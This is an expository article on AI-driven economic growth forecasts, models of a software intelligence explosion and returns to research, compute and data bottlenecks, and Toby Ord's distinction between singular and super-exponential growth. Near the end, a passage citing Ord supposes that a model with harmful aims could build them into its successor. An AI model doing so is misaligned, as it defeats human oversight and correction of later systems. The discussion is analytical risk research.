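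### Forecasts and figures up to 2026

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl write that economics is "far from a consensus" on how AI will affect growth. The forecasts in Harford (2025), *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, range from that of the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, through that of the investment firm ARK Invest, to that of the research group Epoch AI. Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists two estimates from 2023 within that range, one by economists at Goldman Sachs and one by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. For forecasts of extra growth, the table uses a baseline of 2% a year without that extra growth.

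| Forecaster | Forecast | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2% a year | 35 years |
| Acemoglu | 0.1 points extra | 33 years |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points extra | 20 years |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 points extra | 15 years |
| ARK Invest | 7% a year | 10 years |
| Epoch AI | over 20% a year | under 4 years |

Much of the gap exists because the forecasters answered different questions. Acemoglu's figure is for the next few years, while Epoch's applies only once certain preconditions are met, so both could turn out to be right.

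AI's effect on American productivity has been small so far. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited by the École normale supérieure in Paris (ENS, 2026), estimate that output per hour grew about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than its pre-pandemic trend in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. That is more than Acemoglu expected from AI, but other factors may have caused some of it.

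Investment has grown much faster. US spending on computing equipment and software rose by 16.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, judged that output would have been markedly weaker without AI. The five largest data-centre companies spent about $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, which cites estimates of $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. This spending counts towards output as soon as a company builds a data centre, even if the AI it runs never replaces a worker. It therefore shows what investors expect but is poor evidence that the feedback loop has started.

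The economist William Nordhaus proposed checking more directly whether productivity growth is speeding up and capital is taking a rising share of income, as should happen if machines are becoming good substitutes for people. He applied tests of this kind to American data in 2015, and again in a version published in 2021, concluding that a singularity was not near. But the test of capital's share could miss an approaching singularity. In the 2017 paper's example of almost complete automation, the automated goods become so cheap that capital still earns only about a third of income, much as it does today.

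## The software intelligence explosion

Software research and chip research can speed each other up, but new chips take months or years to make. Better software can run on the computers a company already owns, so AI might improve explosively without new hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI systems becoming dramatically more capable through better software while computing power stays fixed. "Software" here covers everything except the hardware, including training methods, training data, neural network design and the tools that programmers build around a model.

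### Software, chips and factories

Good used "intelligence explosion" for any runaway process in which machines design better machines. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, divides the process by what AI improves. Forethought also published Eth and Davidson's report.

In the software loop, AI does the work of researchers and engineers at AI companies, writing software that makes AI better. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them. This improves the chips without requiring more factories. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows as well.

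Forethought expects AI to take over these jobs in that order. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies have plenty of data on how their own staff work. Chip research relies more on specialists who pass on their knowledge in person, and chip production needs advanced robots. Each type of explosion therefore adds a loop:

| Explosion | Loops | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
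|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | software | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% | 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | software, chip technology | many months to refit factories and print new chips | about 75% | 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | software, chip technology, chip production | years to build new factories | about 90% | 10²³ times |

Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra computing power. If new software gets the same result from half as many calculations, effective compute doubles. The last column is Forethought's estimate of how far effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits, with the energy available on earth.

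Forethought calls these numbers very rough. The chances assume that AI has already automated the work, and they don't account for regulation or war. They increase from the top of the table to the bottom because physical production has the simplest feedback, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots as long as materials last. But production also has the longest delays, so a full-stack explosion could start at about the pace of 2020–24 and take years to become fast.

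The type of explosion also affects who gains power. Forethought expects a software explosion to favour the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. A full-stack explosion would spread power more widely, including to countries with a strong industrial base, such as China.

### A century in a decade

All of these are explosions in the abilities of AI itself. A technology explosion is a similar acceleration across science and engineering, from medicine to materials. An industrial explosion is very rapid growth in physical production, as AI and robots build factories, power stations and more robots. The economists' term "explosive growth" is closest to the industrial explosion, because it refers to the output of goods and services.

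Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sums up the technology explosion as "a century in a decade". All the advances that people would expect by 2125 at the last century's pace would arrive within ten years, an average speed-up factor of ten. To illustrate this, the paper compresses 1925 to 2025 into one decade. People walk on the moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

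If technology advanced ten times faster, people wouldn't think ten times faster to keep up. The paper compares their position to living through the twentieth century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The forecast relies on how fast research effort is growing. Forethought estimates that AI becomes about ten times cheaper to run each year and that the computing power available for it grows about 2.5-fold, so companies can run 25 times as many AI workers each year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, and Forethought concludes that AI's effort is growing more than 500 times as fast. That figure exaggerates the difference because it compares annual percentages (2,400% with 4%). Measured by doubling time, AI's research effort grows about 80 times as fast, doubling in about 11 weeks while human effort takes 17.7 years. Even so, total research effort would grow far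 faster than now once AI contributed as much as people do.

This argument doesn't depend on a software intelligence explosion, because it only assumes that AI's research effort keeps growing at roughly its recent rate. A software explosion also wouldn't guarantee a century of progress in a decade. Forethought expects mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow and expensive.

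### When software growth accelerates

Eth and Davidson use "ASARA" (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) to mean AI that can handle the whole process of developing better AI. They expect research to suddenly become much faster soon after ASARA arrives, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it has human ones. Progress might then keep accelerating or slow down again.

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues estimated how large this workforce might be in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and AI models in one set of tests used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first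 number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, which they say could be off by a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how the growth of this workforce compares with the rising difficulty of new ideas. Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

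dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *t* is time, and dA/dt is how fast that quality improves. *E* is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the speedup is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of *A* halves every time *A* doubles.

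Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research labour. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so

E = kA

where *k* is a constant. Putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where *c* is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

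The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. The returns to research effort, *r*, is the number of times software doubles, over a period of steady growth, for each doubling of total research effort. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the work. For example, with λ = 0.8 and β = 1, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, so the eleventh takes four times as long as the first.

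Ord instead uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β. This exponent and λ/β pass 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but their values usually differ. For example, when λ = 1 and β = 0.5, λ/β is 2 and Ord's *r* is 1.5.

The assumption E = kA is easier to justify when software gets cheaper to run than when it gets smarter, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one more capable researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable" for smarter software. It could also be too cautious, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace a genius.

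### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues worked through an example with numbers from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill. Averaging the central estimates for three fields of AI research gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. (Ord's exponent is also 1.39 here, because β happens to be almost exactly 1.)

With λ − β = 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The first doubling is assumed to take 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability.

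| Doubling | Length in months | Month in which it ends | Software quality (start = 1) | Pace of progress (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 6th | 1.1 | 15.1 | 64 | 5.1 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 | 11.4 |

A tenfold increase in pace takes about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues rounded this up to nine, which take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

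By then, a year's progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

All the later doublings together take less than two more months. The whole series takes 4.5 / (1 − 0.76) = 18.75 months, at which point software quality in the model becomes infinite. Chan and colleagues see infinite progress in finite time as a sign that such models break down. Researchers have to solve some problems one after another, and hardware speed is limited.

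The model could fail well before month 19. It includes no delay between improving the software and using it, although training a leading AI model now takes about three months. The third doubling already takes less time than that, so the time for one trip round the loop, which Ord calls the generation time, would have to shrink too. But the example also starts at today's pace and leaves out the initial jump from adding millions of AI researchers.

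The value of λ is also surprisingly high. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas models of research usually assume that extra people duplicate some work and that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and *r* stays at 1.39, then β is 0.72, each doubling takes about 82% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times faster after about 23 months. The acceleration is still dramatic, but its timing depends on λ as well as *r*.

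### How uncertain r is

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their results with others, including Davidson and Houlden's 2025 estimate and a 2024 estimate that Erdil and colleagues made using computer chess.

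| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
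| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but five of the seven ranges include values below 1. Eth and Davidson's range starts at 1, and only the range for language models, the field that matters most here, lies entirely above it. But the estimate for language models comes from years in which computing power grew enormously, and some of the progress attributed to better software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, gives much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* could be lower than the historical figure.

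Other errors could make estimates of *r* too high or too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including these would raise *r*. Counting authors misses researchers in neighbouring fields, which matters if their numbers grew at a different rate. Most estimates measure how efficiently companies train AI, but the number of AI systems available to do research depends more directly on how efficiently companies run them.

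Ho and Whitfill wrote that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize", and called for experiments. For example, an AI company could give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their results. Such evidence would be much more useful than another estimate from the same historical records.

### Computing power and other frictions

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions that could slow or stop a software explosion. One is diminishing returns, which *r* measures. The others are shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time no matter how able the researchers are.

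Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can substitute for computing power. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a huge AI workforce could make up for a shortage of chips. In their other model, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Labour and computing power are then strong complements (the elasticity of substitution is about zero), so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

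In the second model, more efficient software doesn't increase the number of useful experiments a company can run. Suppose a useful experiment has to be one-hundredth the size of a leading training run, and a company has enough chips for 200 such experiments a year. If software becomes twice as efficient, each chip does twice as much useful work, but the leading training run also doubles in effective compute, so each experiment has to double too. The company can still run only 200 a year.

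Nobody knows which model is right. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in large systems, but AI developers already extrapolate successfully from small training runs, and better researchers might extrapolate further. Whitfill and Wu had data on only four companies, so their answer depended heavily on which model they chose.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in between. It applies the CES formula, which Hanson used to combine growth modes, to labour and computing power. With an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times, but that would fit a year's progress into 12 days. A shortage of chips could therefore prevent endless acceleration and still allow enormous change.

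Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Data is a tighter constraint in some fields than in others. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can generate their own practice material and check the answers, but in biology they may need to wait for laboratory results.

There is little direct evidence on tasks that resist automation. In the July 2026 model of research sectors, these tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, but no one knows which research tasks will prove hardest to automate. Developers can reduce training time by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of retraining it from scratch, and by making each run more efficient, but it is unclear how much time either method can save.

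### What counts as an explosion?

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses advances "that would otherwise take years into months or less". This definition describes a change in speed that people would notice, but it doesn't specify how many months the advances can take or how long the fast period has to last. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an exact test is a matter for future work.

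Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as growth in which, with chips and human labour fixed, the growth rate keeps rising as the technology improves, however far it improves. In Tadepalli's model, this condition is equivalent to the technology reaching infinity in finite time.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. This acceleration can stop after a while, for example when progress runs into a bottleneck.

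Two invented cases show how much the choice matters. In the slow case, λ is only 0.05 greater than β and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Growth keeps accelerating, but progress would take about ten years and 66 doublings to become ten times faster. Those doublings would multiply software quality by about 10²⁰, far beyond the 10¹² that Forethought thinks physically possible. In the fast case, AI speeds up its own development until progress is 30 times faster, and then a shortage of chips stops further acceleration.

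| Definition | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Years of progress in months | no | yes |
| Growth rate that keeps rising | yes, in the model | no |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | yes | yes, until the limit |
| Infinity in finite time | yes, in the model | no |

The fast case is more important for anyone preparing for the effects of AI, so the definition by speed is the most useful one for policy. But an observer can apply it only once progress is already very fast. Self-sustaining acceleration is easier to look for in advance, and Chan and colleagues regard it as necessary for an explosion in their sense.

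Tadepalli's model also makes it clearer what to measure, because it doesn't assume that AI does all the research. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a given quantity of computing power does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold back research, much as the tenth task held back the ten-task economy. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks and eventually gains little. Models that simply add up research labour leave out these limits, and so imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

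An explosion in this model requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability. For efficiency, Tadepalli divided the growth rate of AI efficiency, 0.92 a year, by that of research labour, 0.86 a year, and got 1.07. (These are continuous rates, so 0.86 means that research labour grows about 2.4-fold each year.) The estimate for capability, 3.45, is based on AI systems' time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the systems succeed at it 50% of the time. If research tasks vary in length as much as the tasks in METR's tests do, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research that people still do.

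Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support one. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so the result doesn't address the issue Whitfill and Wu raised. It is a more dependable finding that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Better data on how quickly AI is becoming more efficient to run would therefore help settle the question more than better data on any other input.

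Cunningham and colleagues also allow for partial automation. In simplified form, their condition is

r × *m* > 1

where *m* is the percentage by which research effort rises when software improves by 1%. If AI does all the research and E = kA, then *m* is 1 and the condition is simply r > 1. If AI does only part of it and *m* is 0.5, an *r* of 1.39 gives 0.69. AI still speeds up research, but progress would slow down unless the company also added people or chips.

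They then estimated how close AI development is to the threshold, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI uses to compare AI models. To reach the threshold, each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, each one-point rise has made research about 9% more productive, judging by reports of how much AI helps engineers. By this rough calculation, the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration, but it has been getting stronger.

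Even a self-sustaining acceleration might affect only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become very good at tasks where a computer can check the answer while improving slowly at everything else. Growth may also come in short spurts. If AI makes one part of the training process far more efficient but not another, the unimproved part soon takes up most of the computing power and progress stalls.

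### Naam's case against an explosion

In September 2026 Naam argued that, on the best current data, the feedback loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, but disputes the prediction of a sudden explosion into superintelligence. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that this forecast could be wrong too.

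Naam's main arguments, as Smith (2026) summarises them in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, are that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short parts of the research process, that each gain in AI capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that faster progress requires exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. In a second article, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubted that large swarms of AI agents would bring dramatic gains. If that is right, 20 million AI researchers would achieve much less than 20 million human ones.

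Evidence against the claim about acceleration appeared less than six weeks later, when METR reported faster progress at Anthropic and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The claim about resources has held up better. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, agreed that progress had accelerated but found that each unit of progress required more resources than before.

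Naam estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times as strong. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is much smaller, although Naam's chart links to their model. They put the gap at 9% to 15%, which requires a loop about 1.7 times as strong. The estimates probably differ because they use different data, and the data are weak because AI companies publish little about how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

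In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI is well suited to AI research because the results are easy to check. For example, developers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Advances can also be useful beyond their original purpose. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work for images and much else. Patel expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

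Cindy Wu objected that choosing a good measure is most of the difficulty, because an AI can learn to score well without becoming more useful. Patel answered partly with a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Data accounted for more of the progress than model design did, and most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in other subjects, so an AI that replaced them could do it too. This answer is reasonable for the early stage of training but less convincing for skills such as managing a long project, where success can't be checked quickly.

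The best reply to Naam is that a loop can be far too weak today and still become strong enough once AI does all the research. A loop that needs to be five to ten times stronger has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the threshold. If *r* is 1.39, *m*, the response of research effort to better software, is only about 0.07 to 0.14. Such a low value is plausible while people still do much of the work. Full automation would raise *m* to 1 and the strength of the loop to 1.39, even if ideas were as hard to find as before.

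This reply fails if *r* is below 1. At the chess estimate of 0.83, for example, full automation would speed up research at first, but progress would then gradually slow. The reply also fails if a few essential tasks can't be automated for decades, or if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Naam's estimate is therefore decent evidence that a software intelligence explosion wasn't under way in September 2026, but weak evidence about what will happen when AI can do all of the research.

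## Toby Ord's distinction between singular and super-exponential growth

In the usual models of a software intelligence explosion, growth that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity on a definite date. In August 2026, Ord showed that these models leave out a large class of cases in which growth outpaces every exponential but stays finite on every date. He calls growth singular only if it reaches a mathematical singularity. The kind of growth a feedback loop can produce depends mostly on its generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes.

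### A gap in the usual equation

The models boil down to

dA/dt = *k* × A^*r*

where *A* measures an AI system's capability or efficiency and *k* is a constant. (This *r* is Ord's exponent, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β.) The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out how the date of infinity moves as the exponent falls towards 1. If *A* and *k* both start at 1, an exponent of 2 gives infinity at time 1, an exponent of 1.1 gives it at time 10, and an exponent of 1.01 gives it at time 100. The date recedes but never goes away until the exponent is exactly 1.

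So this equation has nothing between exponential growth and infinity. The gap comes from the choice of formula, as Ord shows with a different one:

dA/dt = A × log A

Here the growth rate is log *A* (the natural logarithm), which rises without limit as *A* grows, so growth is super-exponential. But the logarithm rises so slowly that *A* never becomes infinite. If *A* starts at 10, it is about 520 at time 1, 24 million at time 2 and 10²⁰ at time 3. This is double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially.

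To test any formula of the form dA/dt = f(A), one can add up the time that each small gain takes. At level *A*, a gain of dA takes dA / f(A), so the whole climb from the starting level A₀ takes

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

*A* reaches infinity at t* if and only if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. He adds that f(A) must stay above zero throughout, or growth stops. With an exponent of 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total is finite. With A log A, the hundredth doubling takes about a hundredth of a unit of time and the thousandth about a thousandth. These times shrink like the terms of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ..., whose sum grows without limit, so *A* never reaches infinity.

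A small change to a growth equation can make the growth singular. Moravec tried a growth rate similar to *A* log *A* and got a double exponential, but when he squared the factor containing the logarithm, he found "the singularity is back". Ord says "singular" instead of "hyperbolic" because some of these equations reach infinity along other curves. With d*A*/dt = e^*A*, for example, *A* grows more slowly as it nears infinity than a hyperbola that reaches infinity at the same time.

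Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec that Ord cites, he preferred a growth rate of A log A to one with A raised to a power above 1, because it avoids getting "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He believed the long-run data already showed double-exponential growth.

The formula could describe real research if *A* were the number of AI researchers and they learned a little from one another, so that each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of *A*. But this would no longer hold if they duplicated slightly more work. If research feedback were instantaneous, Ord would have treated the whole class as a footnote.

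### Loops that take time

An equation for dA/dt assumes that every improvement immediately starts contributing to further progress. Ord compares the real process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. With the two 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises in steps that are usually too short to hear. In AI research, a step can last months or years.

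In a continuous equation, growth in proportion to the square of the current level is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth in discrete steps does not. In Roodman's toy economy, each generation added the square of the current level, so the stocks went from 1 to 2, 6 and 42. The next levels are 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and every later one is also finite. If a generation lasts 25 years, the economy never reaches infinity on any date, however fast it grows.

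Ord then lets the length of the loop vary and proves that *A* reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of loops can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite total, *A* has a ceiling no matter how many loops it goes through. When both conditions hold, infinitely many loops fit into a finite time and *A* grows past every level.

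A process must meet both conditions to reach infinity, however easily it meets one of them. In one of Ord's examples, the first loop takes one unit of time, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on, and each loop multiplies *A* by 2^A. With years as the unit and a starting level of 1, *A* goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and passes 10⁶¹⁹ after 25 months. It never reaches infinity, because the loop times have no finite total. In the other example, the *n*th loop takes 1/n^1.01, slightly less than the 1/*n* of the first example, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. This process reaches infinity after about 100.6 years, but *A* has only just passed 500 after a century, and all the remaining growth comes in the last seven months.

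"Singular" is therefore a bad synonym for "fast". The non-singular one of these two processes would be far more alarming to live through.

### Why doubling times can mislead

The speed explosion, in which AI researchers run on ever faster processors, meets both of Ord's conditions. Speed doubles in every loop, and the loop times have a finite total:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used continuous equations in which a fixed yearly budget buys artificial computer scientists, and a larger community of them makes the price of computing fall faster. In these equations, the community's capacity becomes infinite after a finite time that depends on the budget. If one year's spending could buy a workforce equal to all human computer scientists at the starting price, this took about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget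 it took 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21½. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, and predicted only that the community's capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

According to Ord, Moravec noticed that a quadratic speed-up is enough to keep the total time finite, so the machines don't have to double in speed each time. If the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast as the first, the loops take 2 + ½ + 2/9 + ⅛ + ... years, which comes to about 3.3. If it is only *n* times as fast, they take 2 + 1 + ⅔ + ½ + ... years, and the total has no limit. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) found that progress is merely exponential if computing power grows in step with knowledge, but reaches a singularity if computing power grows as the square of knowledge. He seems to have been surprised, as he had expected the region between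 these cases to be tame and put an exclamation mark after the finding.

In the speed explosion, generation time and doubling time are the same, so it is easy to confuse them. In general, the doubling time is the length of a loop divided by the number of doublings in it. It can fall because loops get shorter or because each loop produces more doublings. The table compares a process whose loops halve in length and each double the level with one whose loops each take a year but produce one doubling, then two, then four, and so on.

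| Loop | Average doubling time in both cases | Shrinking loop ends | Level | Fixed loop ends | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | month 12 | 2 | month 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 months | month 18 | 4 | month 24 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 months | month 21 | 8 | month 36 | 128 |
| 4 | 1.5 months | month 22.5 | 16 | month 48 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 0.75 months | month 23.25 | 32 | month 60 | 2.1 billion |

The two loops have the same doubling time in each round, and in both it falls towards zero. After five rounds, the fixed loop is 67 million times higher than the shrinking loop. But the fixed loop always stays finite, while the shrinking loop passes every finite level before month 24.

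A complete list of doublings would distinguish the two. In the fixed loop, one doubling takes 12 months, the next two take six months each and the next four take three months each, so each round adds another year to the total. But an observer only ever has the beginning of the list. Generation time is more useful because engineers can ask how short a training run or a chip factory's production cycle could get, without knowing how capable the AI will be. A loop that can't get shorter than some minimum, however small, can't produce singular growth.

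Rising growth rates can mislead in the same way. Ord imagines a measure of AI that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, the level after *t* months is roughly

A = e^(0.05*t*²)

The level reaches about 1,300 times its starting value after one year and three trillion times after two. The doubling time falls to 18 days and then to nine, but the level remains finite at every date.

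Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% can't be the early part of a hyperbola, because under the power equation, growth that rose from 10% to 20% in a month would become infinite within the next month. Gentler acceleration is much harder to classify. After readings of 10% and 11%, a steady rise gives 12% and a hyperbola gives 12.2%. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to detect that difference.

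### A floor under the loop

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that might improve AI vary widely in length. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, developing a better method for the main training run takes months, and an AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so their gains should soon run out unless the slower parts improve as well.

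If the loops of the speed explosion can't get shorter than three months, about the time it now takes to train a leading model, they last 24, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3, ... months. At the end of year four, when the original version reaches infinity, speed has doubled five times and is 32 times its starting level. It keeps doubling every three months, growing 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

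Ord expects something like this, and sketches a trajectory in four phases:

- People do all the research, and *A* grows exponentially at human speed.
- AI takes over more and more of the work. Loops get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so this phase is super-exponential, although the climb slows towards the end.
- Research is fully automatic and the loops are as short as they can get. *A* grows exponentially again, now at machine speed.
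- *A* approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens into an S.

This assumes that every loop improves *A* by the same proportion. If every loop added the same amount instead, growth at the floor would be linear. Over the first three phases, the curve looks much like Hanson's picture of an old growth mode, a transition and a faster mode.

Progress might stop short of the limit of intelligence itself, at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or because training data lack information that nobody has written down. It might also stall much earlier because of some weakness in the AI that began the process. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

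Li and colleagues proved that a fixed lag prevents growth from becoming infinite in finite time. They also calculated that if better software in Chan and colleagues' equation takes three months to join the research workforce, the logarithm of *A* ends up doubling about every 6.4 months. Software that had doubled 20 times would then have doubled a total of about 40 times half a year later. The proof doesn't cover systems in which some improvements help immediately.

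Since hardly anyone expected a real quantity to become infinite, the floor matters mainly because it changes when the acceleration ends. On a hyperbolic path, most of the growth comes in the last weeks before the singularity. On Ord's path, the growth rate stops rising well before that date, and the machine-speed phase could last for years if the ceiling is high.

If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the growth curve would keep its shape, but developers would make a decade of progress every year. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord thought that recursive self-improvement could credibly cause an explosion but probably wouldn't, and that even a temporary speed-up would be dangerous. AI might accelerate work on capabilities more than work on safety. A model with harmful aims could build them into its successor. Society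 could skip past weaker systems whose accidents it would have learned from. A laboratory one year behind its rival could suddenly be many years behind, for example ten years if the rival's research ran at ten times the normal speed.

### What an observer could know, and when

Ord concedes that the distinction between singular and merely super-exponential growth depends on what happens as *A* or time goes to infinity, and real processes stop fitting the equations long before then. Measurements over a limited period therefore can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the formula, because returns can strengthen or weaken later. An estimate of returns above 1 is still limited evidence for an explosion. Near the borderline, tiny differences in returns determine the outcome, and the available measurements are rough.

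Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows. This is sensible because a company can measure those times with a calendar, whereas measuring returns requires an agreed scale for intelligence.

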